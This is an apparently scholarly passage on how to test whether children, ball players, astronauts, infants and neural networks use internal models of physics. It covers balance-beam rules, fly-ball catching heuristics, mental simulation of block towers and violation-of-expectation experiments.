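Suppose a tester puts 1 to 3 weights on one of the first three pegs of each arm. There are nine ways to load each arm, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 possible problems. In 63 of them, weight and distance do not conflict. The other 18 consist of six conflict-weight, six conflict-distance and six conflict-balance problems.

A child who uses weight alone gets 51 problems right, missing 18 distance problems and 12 conflict problems. Using distance when the weights are equal raises the score to 69. An adder, who compares weight plus distance on each arm, gets 77. The adder misses only the problems with 2 weights on peg 2 of one arm and either 1 weight on peg 3 or 3 weights on peg 1 of the other. Both sums are 4, so the adder predicts that the beam will balance, but the torques are 4 and 3.

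If the tester picks 20 problems at random, allowing repeats, the chance that an adder gets them all right is

(77/81)²⁰ ≈ 0.36

| Rule | Correct out of 81 | Chance of 20 right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 51 | 0.0001 |
| Weight, then distance | 69 | 0.04 |
| Addition | 77 | 0.36 |
| Torque | 81 | 1 |

A perfect score is therefore strong evidence against weight alone, but it favours torque over addition by only 1 to 0.36, or about 2.8 to 1. If the tester had thought the two equally likely beforehand, there would still be a 27% chance that the child was adding. The child would have to answer about 60 random problems, all correctly, for the score to favour torque by 20 to 1.

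One well-chosen problem can be almost as informative. Suppose the left arm has 1 weight at distance 5 and the right arm has 2 weights at distance 3. A child who adds weight and distance gets 6 and 5, and so expects the left arm to drop. The torques are 5 and 6, so the right arm drops. Even if children using either rule slip on one answer in 20, a correct answer favours torque over addition by at least 19 to 1.

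A random test would rarely include this problem. With weights and distances from 1 to 5, there are 625 problems, and addition agrees with torque on 573 of them. In 44 of the other 52, one rule predicts that the beam will balance and the other that it will tip. The rules pick opposite arms in only eight problems, where the weight and distance are 1 and 5, in either order, on one arm and 2 and 3, in either order, on the other.

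### Choosing problems and reading the errors

The tester should begin by writing down every rule the agent might plausibly be using, including unattractive ones such as always following distance. For a ball player, the list would include rules of thumb for catching. The next step is to work out what each rule predicts for every available problem and pick those on which the rules disagree. The problem that exposes an adder is no use against a child who looks only at weight, because the arm with more weight does drop. But three problems are enough to give five rules five different patterns:

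| Left arm | Right arm | Torque | Weight alone | Weight, then distance | Addition | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 weight, peg 5 | 2 weights, peg 3 | right | right | right | left | left |
| 2 weights, peg 3 | 5 weights, peg 1 | left | right | right | right | left |
| 2 weights, peg 1 | 2 weights, peg 4 | right | balance | right | right | right |

A child who guesses among the three possible answers would match the torque pattern one time in 27, so the tester needs more than one problem of each kind. The order of the problems also matters. Hardiman and colleagues note that in some of Siegler's practice problems, each beam differed from the previous one by a single weight. A child who has just seen a beam balance can predict that adding a weight to one arm will make that arm drop, without any rule for combining weight with distance.

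The problems should also be easy enough to judge. In the first problem of the table, the torques differ by only 1, so a child who estimates them roughly might get it wrong even without adding weight and distance. A longer beam allows a larger difference. With 1 weight at distance 9 against 3 weights at distance 5, the sums are 10 and 8, but the torques are 9 and 15. If a child chooses the single weight here and in similar problems, addition is a better explanation than a poor estimate.

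Asking for an amount can reveal more than asking which way a beam will tip. Wilkening and Anderson, whose work McClelland and Jenkins describe, showed people one arm of a beam and let them adjust the weight at a fixed distance on the other until they thought it would balance. Suppose the left arm has 2 weights on peg 3, and the child has to balance it with weights on peg 1 of the right arm. The correct answer is 6, but a child who adds weight and distance would choose 4, and one who ignores distance would choose 2. A child who followed Rule II strictly would find no answer, because unequal weights would tip the beam toward the heavier side and equal weights would tip it toward the side with the greater distance. The tester has to choose the peg carefully, because on peg 2 both torque and addition give the answer 3.

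Between the ages of 9 and 20, people in this task became more sensitive to distance. McClelland and Jenkins warn that such a trend could mean either that each person gives distance more importance or that more people use it at all. To find out which, a tester would have to look at each person's answers separately instead of averaging them.

A child's errors can reveal which rule the child follows, even when the score is good. In eight of the problems, one arm's number of weights and peg number are 1 and 5, in either order, and the other arm's are 2 and 3. A child who adds the two numbers on each arm gets none of these right. A child who looks only at weight gets four right, and a child who looks only at distance gets the other four. A perfect score would rule out these three rules, but the child could still be using another wrong rule. For example, a child who thinks the arm whose two numbers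 are closer together will drop would get all eight right, but would wrongly expect 1 weight on peg 1 to outweigh 1 weight on peg 4.

All these problems put weights on only one peg of each arm, so a person can always be right without calculating a torque, by comparing the ratio of the weights with the ratio of the distances. Hardiman and colleagues point out that this was enough for Inhelder and Piaget's tasks too, because even the most advanced children apparently never used more than one position on each side. To test for the general rule, the experimenter has to load several pegs. If the left arm has one weight on each of pegs 1 and 4, and the right arm has one on each of pegs 2 and 3, the torques are 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the beam balances. An agent that added the logarithms of all the distances would expect the right arm to drop, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the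 distances, and 2 × 3 is more than 1 × 4.

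## Separate a model of the dynamics from rules of thumb in people

People show their intuitive physics in their movements as well as their answers, and a rule of thumb may guide their movements too. The most disputed example is the baseball outfielder, who starts running while a ball hit from perhaps 60 metres away is still rising and reaches it as it comes down. Richard Dawkins wrote that such a player "behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations". *Embodied Heuristics* quotes this view to oppose it. To calculate the ball's path, the player would need to know its initial angle and speed, its mass, the air resistance and the strength of gravity, and the result would still leave out wind and spin. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a player could reach the ball without knowing any of these.

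### How to catch a fly ball without predicting it

Suppose there is no air resistance, and the ball leaves the bat at the fielder's eye height and heads straight towards the fielder. Its upward speed is u and its horizontal speed is v, so it returns to eye height after a time T = 2u/g. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, derive what a fielder standing at the landing point would see:

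1. At time t, the ball's height above the eye is ut − gt²/2. Because u = gT/2, this equals (gt/2)(T − t).
2. The ball's horizontal distance from the fielder is v(T − t).
3. The tangent of the elevation angle α, the angle by which the fielder looks up at the ball, is the height divided by the distance. The factor T − t cancels.

tan α = gt / (2v)

The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate, g/(2v), for the whole flight. It grows unevenly for a fielder who stands anywhere else. If the ball travels at 15 metres per second horizontally and stays up for 4 seconds, it lands 60 metres away, and three stationary fielders would see these values:

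| Time | 50 m from the bat | 60 m from the bat | 70 m from the bat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 s | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 s | 2.94 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The tangent speeds up for the fielder who is too close and slows down for the one who is too far back, so each can use the change to decide which way to run. They can also use it to decide how fast to run, because a fielder who keeps the tangent growing at any constant rate c will meet the ball. After t seconds, the ball's height above eye level equals ct times its horizontal distance from the fielder. When the ball returns to eye level, this height is zero but ct is not, so the distance must be zero. The fielder at 70 metres can keep the rate constant by running forward at 2.5 metres per second, which makes the tangent grow by 0.28 every second.

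Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation. It also works on real balls, because the last step of the argument doesn't require a parabola. Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018) prove in *No free lunch in ball catching* that it still leads to the ball when something like air resistance distorts the path, provided the fielder can run fast enough. For balls hit to one side, the fielder needs an additional rule, such as keeping the ball in a constant compass direction.

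The strategy is a rule of thumb in the strict sense. A fielder can follow it without knowing where the ball will land, and nothing in it represents gravity or the ball's speed. Höfer and colleagues also prove that the angles it uses don't determine how those angles will change next. The angles are therefore not the ball's state, and nobody could predict the rest of the flight from them alone.

### Impossible balls and altered gravity

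A fielder who predicts where an ordinary fly ball will land and one who follows the rule take similar paths. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren distinguished the two strategies by putting players in virtual reality and changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, so that it followed a physically impossible path (Brown University, 2010). Eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players wore headsets and ran freely in a space 40 feet square while the experimenters recorded the positions of their heads and gloves. The players moved forwards and backwards as the rule predicts. Their movements did not fit the strategy of calculating the landing point, or a rival rule in which fielders run so that the ball's image appears to follow a straight line.

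Warren concluded that players don't need to do heavy computation in their heads. Fielders also behave this way outside the laboratory. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite evidence that they keep to the rule even for pop-ups, balls hit almost straight up that can follow strange, looping paths.

Aguado and López-Moliner dispute the conclusion. They propose that fielders continually predict where and when the ball will land, using what they see together with two things they already know, the size of the ball and the strength of gravity. At the start of the flight, the predicted time remaining is

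T = 2sα′ / (gθ)

where s is the ball's diameter, θ the angle it takes up in the field of view and α′ the rate at which the elevation angle is growing. Under normal gravity this model and the rule produce nearly indistinguishable paths. But if gravity is 10% stronger than a fielder assumes, the model's estimate is 10% too long, which is about a third of a second for a flight of 3.5 seconds. The rule does not mention gravity, so it leads to no such error.

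Aguado and López-Moliner therefore varied gravity by 10% in virtual reality. They analysed the movements of 11 people, who each tried to reach about 900 virtual footballs that landed 3 metres from where they stood. When gravity was stronger, people moved away from the ball, as if they thought they had more time, whereas the rule would have sent them forward. The model fitted best if people gave Earth's gravity a weight of 0.19 and the simulated gravity 0.81, so they had mostly adjusted to what they saw. When they had to time the ball's arrival after it vanished, they seemed to rely more on Earth's gravity.

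This is good evidence that expectations about gravity affect how people run. It is weaker evidence against the rule, which still accounted for 94 to 96% of the variation in running speed, compared with 98% for the model. It also doesn't explain the impossible flights on which Fink's case rested, though the two models may agree about normal ones.

### A rule that a planner would also follow

In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) question the dispute's assumption that running according to the rule and predicting the ball are alternatives. They simulated a catcher with an internal model of the ball's flight, blurred peripheral vision, a limited running speed and delayed reactions. At every step, the catcher planned the movements that would best trade off reaching the ball against effort and uncertainty, made the first one, then looked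 again and replanned.

Belousov and colleagues simulated a ball that flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and came down about 6 metres from the catcher. The tangent of the elevation angle grew at a steady rate, although nobody had programmed that rule into the simulation. The same thing happened when they doubled all the distances. A catcher whose long-range predictions are unreliable does best to keep watching the ball, and the resulting movements look as if the catcher were following the rule.

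When the ball flew over its head too fast for it to follow by running backwards, the simulated catcher turned away, sprinted and looked round again near the landing point, and the tangent no longer grew steadily. Willie Mays made a famous catch like this in the 1954 World Series, running with his back to the ball. Brown University's account suggests luck may have helped him. But the rule only works with a continuous view of the ball, so a player who could do this reliably would have to be using something else.

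These results show that a fielder who uses the rule may still have a model. They don't show that fielders do have one, because Belousov and colleagues built the model into their simulation. Höfer and colleagues had a general-purpose learning procedure search for a direct connection between a camera's input and an agent's movements, with no predictive model, and it also arrived at Chapman's strategy. In other simulations, they found that the rule worked better than prediction when the predictor didn't account for air resistance, while prediction worked better when there were random errors in perception and movement.

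Judgements that the rule can't produce are more informative. A fielder can often tell early on that a ball is out of reach, but the rule only guides running and doesn't predict whether the fielder will reach the ball. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, concluded that people's judgements of whether they can catch a ball do not come from optical acceleration cancellation. Those judgements could still come from another rule of thumb, perhaps one based on past experience of similar balls.

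### Catching a ball in orbit

In 1998 Joseph McIntyre and colleagues studied the question in orbit, where expecting gravity leads to a mistake. A ball launched towards a catcher's hand there keeps a constant speed instead of accelerating. *Gravity as a Strong Prior*, a review of research on gravity and perception, describes how astronauts on a space shuttle caught balls that came towards the hand from above at 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second.

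In orbit, a ball that is 1 metre from the hand and moving towards it at 0.7 metres per second takes 1.4 seconds to arrive. On Earth it would speed up as it fell and arrive in 0.4 seconds. A catcher who divided the distance by the speed would time the catch correctly in orbit, but one who still expected gravity would move too early.

The astronauts did move too early, compared with their timing on Earth. They started to turn the forearm, partly reversed the movement, presumably because they could see that the ball was late, and then caught it. McIntyre and colleagues tested them on the third, ninth and fifteenth days of the flight. The astronauts' movements became smoother, but they continued to start early. A similar expectation may last much longer. Focus on Belgium's *In space, the brain continues to anticipate gravity* (2026) reports that astronauts who had spent months on the International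 Space Station still gripped objects more tightly than necessary, as though the objects might fall.

McIntyre and colleagues concluded that the brain uses an internal model of gravity to supplement vision. The astronauts might instead have had a habit of starting early for anything that came from above, but an experiment on aeroplane flights that produce short periods of weightlessness makes this less likely. According to *Gravity as a Strong Prior*, the participants expected balls moving down to slow and balls moving up to accelerate, the opposite of what happens on Earth. Each weightless period followed a period of extra-strong gravity, and the inner ear's balance organs may respond to the sudden change as if gravity now pulled upwards. If so, people time their movements by the gravity they feel rather than by a fixed habit.

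Other critics, led by Robin Baurès, argued in 2007 that catchers can time their catches by watching the ball continuously, so they don't need a model of gravity. Supporters of the model reply that signals take time to travel from the eye to the muscles, so a catcher who never predicted the ball's motion would always be late. Lacquaniti and Zago (2001) had already reported that people tense their muscles before a falling ball touches the hand, and tense them harder when they expect the ball to have more momentum.

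The astronauts' timing mistakes are better evidence of a representation than their catches, which all succeeded because of how the experimenters had designed the task. The astronauts appear to have an internal value for gravity that affects their timing and can be wrong. But this would represent only one constant. It is unclear whether they could have used it to work out how a ball would fall on the Moon, and two weeks in orbit were not enough to replace it.

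### Do people simulate a tower of blocks?

The theory that people have something like a video game's physics engine in their heads is much more ambitious, because it applies to whole scenes. Its best-known test is *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding* (2013), in which Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people pictures of piled-up blocks and asked how likely each pile was to fall. Their model answers the same question as follows:

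1. It reconstructs the tower, with small random errors in the positions of the blocks.
2. It runs an approximate version of Newton's mechanics forward for a short time and records how many blocks fall.
3. It repeats this with new random errors and averages the results.

Errors in a viewer's estimates can make a simulation predict that a stable block will fall. Suppose a block 10 centimetres wide sticks out 4 centimetres over the edge of the block below. It is stable, because it would have to stick out more than 5 centimetres to fall. If the viewer's estimates of the overhang typically err by 1 centimetre, the block falls in about 16% of the simulated runs. If it sticks out 4.9 centimetres, it is still stable but falls in about 46% of them. People also tend to think that such a block is likely to fall.

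The model's answers correlated at 0.92 with people's average judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match. A version without random errors, which gives the physically correct answers, correlated at only 0.64. But a high correlation doesn't prove that people simulate. For the single overhanging block, someone who thinks "the further out, the more likely to fall" will put every case in the same order as the model. Battaglia and colleagues' better argument was that the same model also fitted judgements about which way a tower would fall, what would happen if some blocks were heavier and which blocks would drop if someone bumped the table. A person using rules of thumb would probably need a new one for each question.

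In 2016, Adam Lerer, Sam Gross and Rob Fergus trained a neural network to predict directly from a picture whether a tower of blocks would fall, without simulating the tower. On photographs of real wooden blocks, the network did about as well as people.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected in 2013 that the evidence for the theory depended on which tasks its supporters chose. People judge towers much as a noisy physics engine would, but they do badly on balance beams and on some questions about the paths of moving objects. In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning* (2016), Davis and Marcus argued that simulation works best when the task is to predict, the information is complete and a good theory is available. People often reason without complete information. If you put a sealed flask of tea in a rucksack and go for a walk, you know the tea will still be in the flask when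 you stop, even if you don't know the route, how full the flask is or how the tea will slosh. A simulation would need a value for each of these, and even a thousand runs would not establish the general point that liquid can't leave a sealed container.

Ullman and colleagues, who support the theory, accept that it has limits of this kind. A simulator can test an idea without being able to come up with it. For example, they note that people can judge how well a hidden attracting object would explain the path of a moving one, but only if someone suggests the hidden object to them.

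In *Broken Physics* (2020), Ethan Ludwin-Peery, Davis and colleagues reported a more specific problem. They showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely certain events were. In a scene where a red ball rolls towards a blue ball near the edge of a table, for example, one person might judge how likely the blue ball is to fall off, while another judges how likely the red ball is to hit the blue one *and* the blue one to fall off. The combined event can't be more likely than the blue ball's fall alone. If both things happen in 30 of 100 simulated runs, the blue ball falls in at least 30. But in an experiment with 60 people, and in two larger ones, people consistently rated the combination as more likely. Random variation between a few simulated runs would not produce errors consistently in one direction.

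Ilona Bass and colleagues replied in *Partial Mental Simulation Explains Fallacies in Physical Reasoning* (2021) that people save effort by simulating only the objects that seem relevant. Someone who is asked only about the blue ball may leave out the red one, so nothing in their simulation pushes the blue ball off the table. People include the red ball when the question mentions it. Bass and colleagues built a model that works this way, and it closely fitted people's answers to both the original kinds of scene and new ones.

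This explanation is plausible, and it weakens the claim that conjunction errors refute simulation. It also makes the theory harder to test, because supporters can explain almost any mistake if they wait until they see the answers to decide which objects people left out. They need to predict which objects people will include. On this account, people still have a world model but may not use all of it to answer a question.

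### Simplified shapes and brain activity

Video games also save effort by using simple outlines instead of exact shapes to calculate collisions. If people do the same, they should expect a collision too early when an object heads into a hollow, because a simple outline would cover part of the hollow. Gizdov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yichen Li and colleagues (2023) showed 178 people videos of one irregular shape moving towards another. The second shape disappeared, and people pressed a key when they thought the two had met. Although the true collision times were the same, people pressed about 31 milliseconds earlier, on average, when the moving shape was heading into a hollow than when it was heading for a bulge, as if the hollow were partly filled in.

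The theory of a mental game engine predicts this mistake, but it could also come from how people see shapes. In another of Li's experiments, which involved no movement or prediction, 50 people looked for small additions to a shape and missed more of them inside hollows. Gizdov and colleagues then trained neural networks only to mark which parts of an image belonged to an object. Partway through training, the networks filled in hollows to a similar degree. They had learned nothing about motion, and the experimenters supplied the true speeds and calculated the collisions for them. The experiments are therefore evidence about the objects in people's mental models, but not about whether people use those models to simulate motion.

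Brain scans provide more direct evidence about prediction. In *Decoding Predicted Future States from the Brain's "Physics Engine"* (2025), R. T. Pramod and colleagues scanned people watching physical scenes. In certain areas at the top and front of the brain, activity patterns differed depending on whether objects were touching. The pattern for touching objects was similar to the one that appeared when objects were still apart but viewers could expect them to touch. So these areas seem to carry information about what will happen in a form they also use for what is happening now.

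A physics engine would have this property, but so would a learned association between certain scenes and contact. Scans alone can't show that people's predictions depend on this activity. The result is also coarse, because predicting whether two objects will touch is much simpler than predicting where each will be a second later.

### People who act well and explain badly

Adults can be skilled at handling a physical event and wrong about how they do it, like the cyclist who misdescribes her own steering. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, tested this with catching. They asked 18 people who considered themselves good at ball games how they would know whether to move forwards or backwards to catch a ball. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was a physics student working out an answer from first principles. Some of the others said they used the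 highest point of the ball's flight. That can't be correct, because fielders start running before the ball reaches its highest point, and they can't see when it reaches that point if it is coming towards them.

Most people also don't realize that their gaze rises the whole time they watch a ball that they will catch at eye level. They believe it goes up and then down. The fielder at the landing point in the example above looks up at 18 degrees after 1 second, 33 after 2 and 44 after 3, although the ball starts to fall after 2 seconds. Reed and colleagues asked 24 students to describe how their gaze would change in five situations. Their descriptions scored only 28% for the catch at eye level but as high as 98% for some of the others, and the students were equally confident about all five.

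Reed and colleagues then had nine people catch real balls while paying attention to their gaze, and choose a description of it immediately afterwards. Video confirmed that everyone's gaze rose throughout an eye-level catch. One person chose the correct description, six said that their gaze rose and then stayed constant, and two said that it dropped sharply at the end. Anyone who ran according to either incorrect description would miss the ball. So these eight people's stated beliefs did not control their catching, regardless of whether the rule or a prediction did.

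In these experiments the people were describing themselves. In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains* (2018), Kevin Smith, Peter Battaglia and Edward Vul instead compared people's actions with their explanations for an outside event. A ball swings on a string, and the string suddenly disappears. If this happens at the end of the swing, when the ball is momentarily still, the ball drops straight down. At the lowest point the ball is moving sideways, so it falls in a curve. Psychologists had already found that many people draw these paths incorrectly, for example by showing the ball dropping straight down from the lowest point.

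Smith and colleagues asked people to draw the ball's path, to place a bucket where it would catch the ball, or to cut the string at the moment that would send the ball into a bucket. The drawings were often wrong, and different people made different mistakes. But when the same people caught or released the ball, their choices fitted accurate physics with some uncertainty about what they saw. How good their knowledge seemed depended on which task was used to measure it.

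It would be hard to catch the ball with a simple rule of thumb. Suppose the string is 1 metre long, the ball swings out to 45 degrees on each side, and its lowest point is 1 metre above the floor. Measured from directly below the pivot, a ball that comes loose at the lowest point lands 1.08 metres away. If it comes loose at 22.5 degrees on the way up, it lands 1.44 metres away, but at 45 degrees only 0.71 metres away. Someone who thought that a later release always sends the ball further would place the bucket badly. Still, placing the bucket tests only whether a person knows where the ball lands. They could have learned that roughly without knowing the path it takes, which a drawing would test.

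Smith and colleagues concluded that people use different systems of knowledge for different tasks. If so, someone whose drawing is wrong may still have an accurate model that they can use to catch the ball but not to explain its motion. Like the cyclist, the person with the bucket might understand the falling ball in Wilkenfeld's sense but not in Hills's.

### Human performance as a standard

Researchers often judge an animal or a network by whether it does as well as people, but they first have to decide whether the right answer is what would really happen or what people say would happen. In the tower experiment, noisy physics matched human judgements much better than perfect physics did, so a network that was always right would look less human than one that made people's mistakes. Similarly, in Gizdov and colleagues' work on shapes, the networks matched people best partway through training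 and less well once they had learned to trace the outlines accurately. What would really happen is the better standard for testing whether an agent has a model of the dynamics, while agreement with people helps show whether it works the way they do.

People and machines should also be compared on the same kind of task. A tester who asks a language model to describe the path of a ball released from a pendulum should compare its answer with people's drawings or descriptions, not with how well they catch. A robot that catches balls should be compared with people catching balls. Otherwise the tester may mistake a difference between tasks for a difference between people and machines, since the same person can perform differently on the two tasks.

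Even a fair comparison doesn't show how an agent does the task. A robot that catches fly balls as well as a professional outfielder might be using Chapman's rule, and so might the outfielder. Doing as well as a person is evidence of a world model only if there is separate evidence that people use one for that task. The astronauts' early movements are some evidence that people use one to catch balls falling towards the hand, but the evidence is still divided on whether they use one to run after fly balls.

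A tester also should not demand more of machines than people can deliver. If a few strange errors were enough to show that a network has no model of falling objects, then people's conjunction errors and bad drawings would show the same about people. It is more useful to identify the kind of error each agent makes. An astronaut who reaches for a ball too early makes the mistake that someone with a wrong value for gravity would make, and a tester can look for equally specific mistakes in a crow or a network.

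## Test for surprise at impossible events

Four-month-old babies can't catch a ball, place a bucket or answer questions, but they look longer at some things than at others. In a surprise test, the tester shows a baby two events that look as similar as possible, one of them physically impossible, and measures whether the baby looks longer at the impossible one. Psychologists call this method violation of expectation, and computer scientists have adapted it for neural networks by measuring prediction error instead of looking time.

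### The rotating screen

Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth, although they can lift a cloth and can grasp a toy. He concluded that a hidden object no longer exists for them. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, suggested that babies of this age might just be unable to combine two actions, and devised a test in which they only had to watch. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, then tried it on younger babies. At four and a half months, the procedure was as follows:

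1. A screen lies flat on the floor of a stage. It swings up and away from the baby through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, and then back. The experimenter repeats this until the baby looks for only half as long as at first, or for nine trials at most.
2. The experimenter stands a box behind the screen, which hides the box as it rises.
3. In the possible event, the screen stops at 112 degrees, where it would touch the box, and swings back. In the impossible event, it goes through the full 180 degrees as if nothing were there, then swings back to reveal the box intact. An assistant has secretly lowered the box through the floor and raised it again.
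4. The baby sees the two events in turn, up to four times each. A trial ends when the baby looks away for two seconds or has looked for a minute. Observers who can't see the stage record the looking time.

The babies looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds and at the possible one for 17.7. They might have looked longer because a full swing is more interesting than a short one, so Baillargeon showed other babies the same movements without the box. These babies looked at the full swing for 15.1 seconds and at the short one for 16.2, though each group had only 12 babies.

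The 1985 experiment, with 21 babies aged about five and a half months, had a similar result. A comparison group of 22 saw the box beside the screen, out of its way, and showed no overall preference. At three and a half months, only the babies who had quickly lost interest in the moving screen looked longer at the impossible event (23.8 seconds against 14.7). Baillargeon hadn't planned to divide the babies this way, but she found the same pattern when she repeated the experiment with 24 more.

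Baillargeon and colleagues argued that the impossible event would surprise only a baby who expected both that the box was still behind the screen and that one solid object can't pass through another.

### Did the babies just prefer a familiar movement?

Before the test, the babies had repeatedly watched the screen swing through 180 degrees, so the movement in the impossible event was familiar and the one in the possible event was new. This seemed to strengthen the result, because babies usually look longer at new things. But they sometimes look longer at a familiar thing if they haven't finished taking it in. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that this could explain the result even if babies know nothing about hidden boxes.

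They described looking time with a simple model:

looking time = L ± S ± B ± P

L is how long the baby generally looks. S is the effect of a change in the screen's movement since the familiarisation stage, B is the effect of adding or removing the box, and P is the effect of impossibility. In the original experiment, the impossible event always had the familiar movement, so the effects of S and P could not be separated. To separate them, Bogartz and colleagues familiarised 36 babies with three different events, 12 babies to each, and then showed all of them four events: a full and a short swing, each with and without a box. S and B fitted the looking times well, and adding P made no difference to the fit. Babies familiarised with the full swing without a box looked for 13.9 seconds at the impossible event and 18.7 seconds at the possible one, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

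A further experiment changed only the amount of familiarisation. Babies who had seen the full swing three times looked longer at the impossible event, while those who had seen it seven times looked slightly longer at the possible one. Knowledge of solid objects is unlikely to disappear after four more trials, so familiarity affects looking in this experiment.

But the objection doesn't fit all of Baillargeon's results. The babies who never saw a box had also got used to the full swing, so they should have preferred it too, and they didn't. Babies who were slow to lose interest should have been the ones still preferring the familiar movement, but at three and a half months the fast ones looked longer at the impossible event. The critics also disagree with each other. Susan Rivera and colleagues concluded that babies prefer the full swing because it has more movement, while Bogartz and colleagues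 found no such preference.

*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) defends the method but accepts that longer looking at an impossible event is never sufficient evidence by itself. The tester also needs a control that removes the impossibility but keeps everything else that might attract the baby. In one experiment it describes, a hand let go of a box in mid-air and the box stayed where it was. Babies of four and a half months looked longer at this than when the hand let go of the box on a platform. When the hand kept hold of the box in both places, they looked at both for equally long. There was no familiarisation stage, so a preference for a familiar movement can't explain the difference.

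Other controls give the baby a possible explanation for the seemingly impossible event. In one experiment, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a high window and should have appeared in the window but didn't. Babies of five and a half months looked longer at this than at a short rabbit that passed below the window. But when they had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, they looked equally long at both events, as if they had worked out that one rabbit went in and another came out. Bogartz and his colleagues also dispute this experiment, again arguing that novelty and familiarity can account for the looking times.

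The broadest evidence is *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), which combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at an unexpected event than at an expected one. They also looked 1.7 seconds longer at an expected event that was visually new than at the last familiarisation event. Different factors predicted these two differences, which suggests that visual novelty doesn't explain both. Only the response to visual novelty was larger in studies that continued familiarisation until infants lost interest, and only the response to unexpected events was smaller in older infants.

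So surprise tests usually measure something besides visual novelty. But the effect is small, about 0.3 standard deviations, and the evidence that unsuccessful studies went unpublished is mixed. The studies also covered expectations about people's actions, and they didn't include the rotating-screen experiment, which remains disputed. Other measures haven't settled when babies start tracking hidden objects. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured pupil size instead of looking time and found the effect only in the older group.

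### Toddlers who look correctly and search wrongly

Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment from 1992 in which a ball rolled behind a screen towards a wall. When the screen lifted, infants looked longer if the ball was on the far side of the wall, as though it had gone through. Infants passed a test of this kind at two and a half months.

Two-year-olds do badly on nearly the same problem when they have to find the ball. In 2000 Neil Berthier and colleagues rolled a ball down a ramp behind a panel with four doors. A wall stopped the ball behind one of the doors, and the top of the wall stuck out above the panel so that children could see where the wall was. Three-year-olds usually opened the correct door, but most younger children did little better than chance. But in later experiments, toddlers who only had to watch looked longer when the ball turned up in the wrong place.

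Psychologists deal with such conflicts by distinguishing competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they actually do in a given test. Performance also depends on memory, attention and control of movement, so a child can fail a test despite having the knowledge it is meant to measure. In 2003 Rachel Keen, who worked on the door experiments, pointed out that searching requires a toddler to work out where the ball is before seeing it, whereas looking longer only requires noticing that something is wrong once the ball is in view.

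Margoni and colleagues make a similar distinction. An infant may predict how an event will end and react when it ends differently, or may predict nothing and find the outcome odd only after seeing it. Looking time doesn't distinguish these two cases. The difference matters for claims that an agent has a world model, because such an agent should be able to work out what would happen.

Another explanation is that knowledge of a hidden object can be stronger or weaker. In 1997 Yuko Munakata, James McClelland and colleagues taught seven-month-olds to get a distant toy by pulling a towel or pressing a button. The babies did this more often when the toy was behind a transparent screen than when it was behind an opaque one. Both conditions required the same actions, so an inability to combine actions couldn't explain why the babies did worse with hidden toys. Munakata and colleagues proposed that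 babies gradually form stronger representations of hidden objects with experience. A weak representation may be enough to make an impossible event look odd but not enough to guide a reach.

This account predicts that babies will search more for a familiar toy than a new one when both are hidden, because they should have a stronger representation of the familiar toy. Babies normally prefer to reach for the new one. In a later experiment, seven-month-olds behaved as predicted. If the account is right, there may be no age at which babies suddenly come to know that hidden objects exist, and a baby can know it well enough for one task but not for another.

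People can misuse the distinction between competence and performance to protect a favourite claim, so anyone who blames the test needs evidence that it was at fault. In one case Margoni and colleagues describe, babies of six and a half months repeatedly saw a ball go into a wide container, then failed to react when it seemed to go into one half as wide as the ball. The experimenters suspected that the babies had stopped paying close attention because the events were so alike. When they left the container out of the first stage, new babies did react. Without such an experiment, the failure would have counted as evidence that the babies lacked the knowledge.

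### Prediction error in place of looking time

A neural network has no gaze to measure, but if it predicts the next part of a video, a tester can treat the size of its prediction error as "surprise". The word doesn't imply that the network feels anything.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen. In the possible video it comes out on the other side, and in the impossible one it never comes out. The network makes these errors at five successive moments, with the ball due to reappear at the fourth:

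| Video | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball comes out | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.10 |
| Ball never comes out | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 1.40 |

The impossible video has the larger total, so the network gets this pair right. If it gets 58 of 100 pairs right, it scores 58%, while guessing would score about 50%. The tester could also calculate relative surprise by dividing the difference between the two totals by their sum, which here gives 0.30 / 2.50 = 0.12.

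Comparing total errors can give the wrong result. If a cloud passed through the background of the possible video and added 0.20 to each of the first two errors, that video's total would be 1.50 and the network would get the pair wrong, even though it reacted at the right moment. A similar accident could make a network get the pair right when it didn't react to the missing ball. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the error only where and when the violation is visible. Comparing the largest single error in each video would also help here, because the impossible video still has the larger peak, 0.48 against 0.42.

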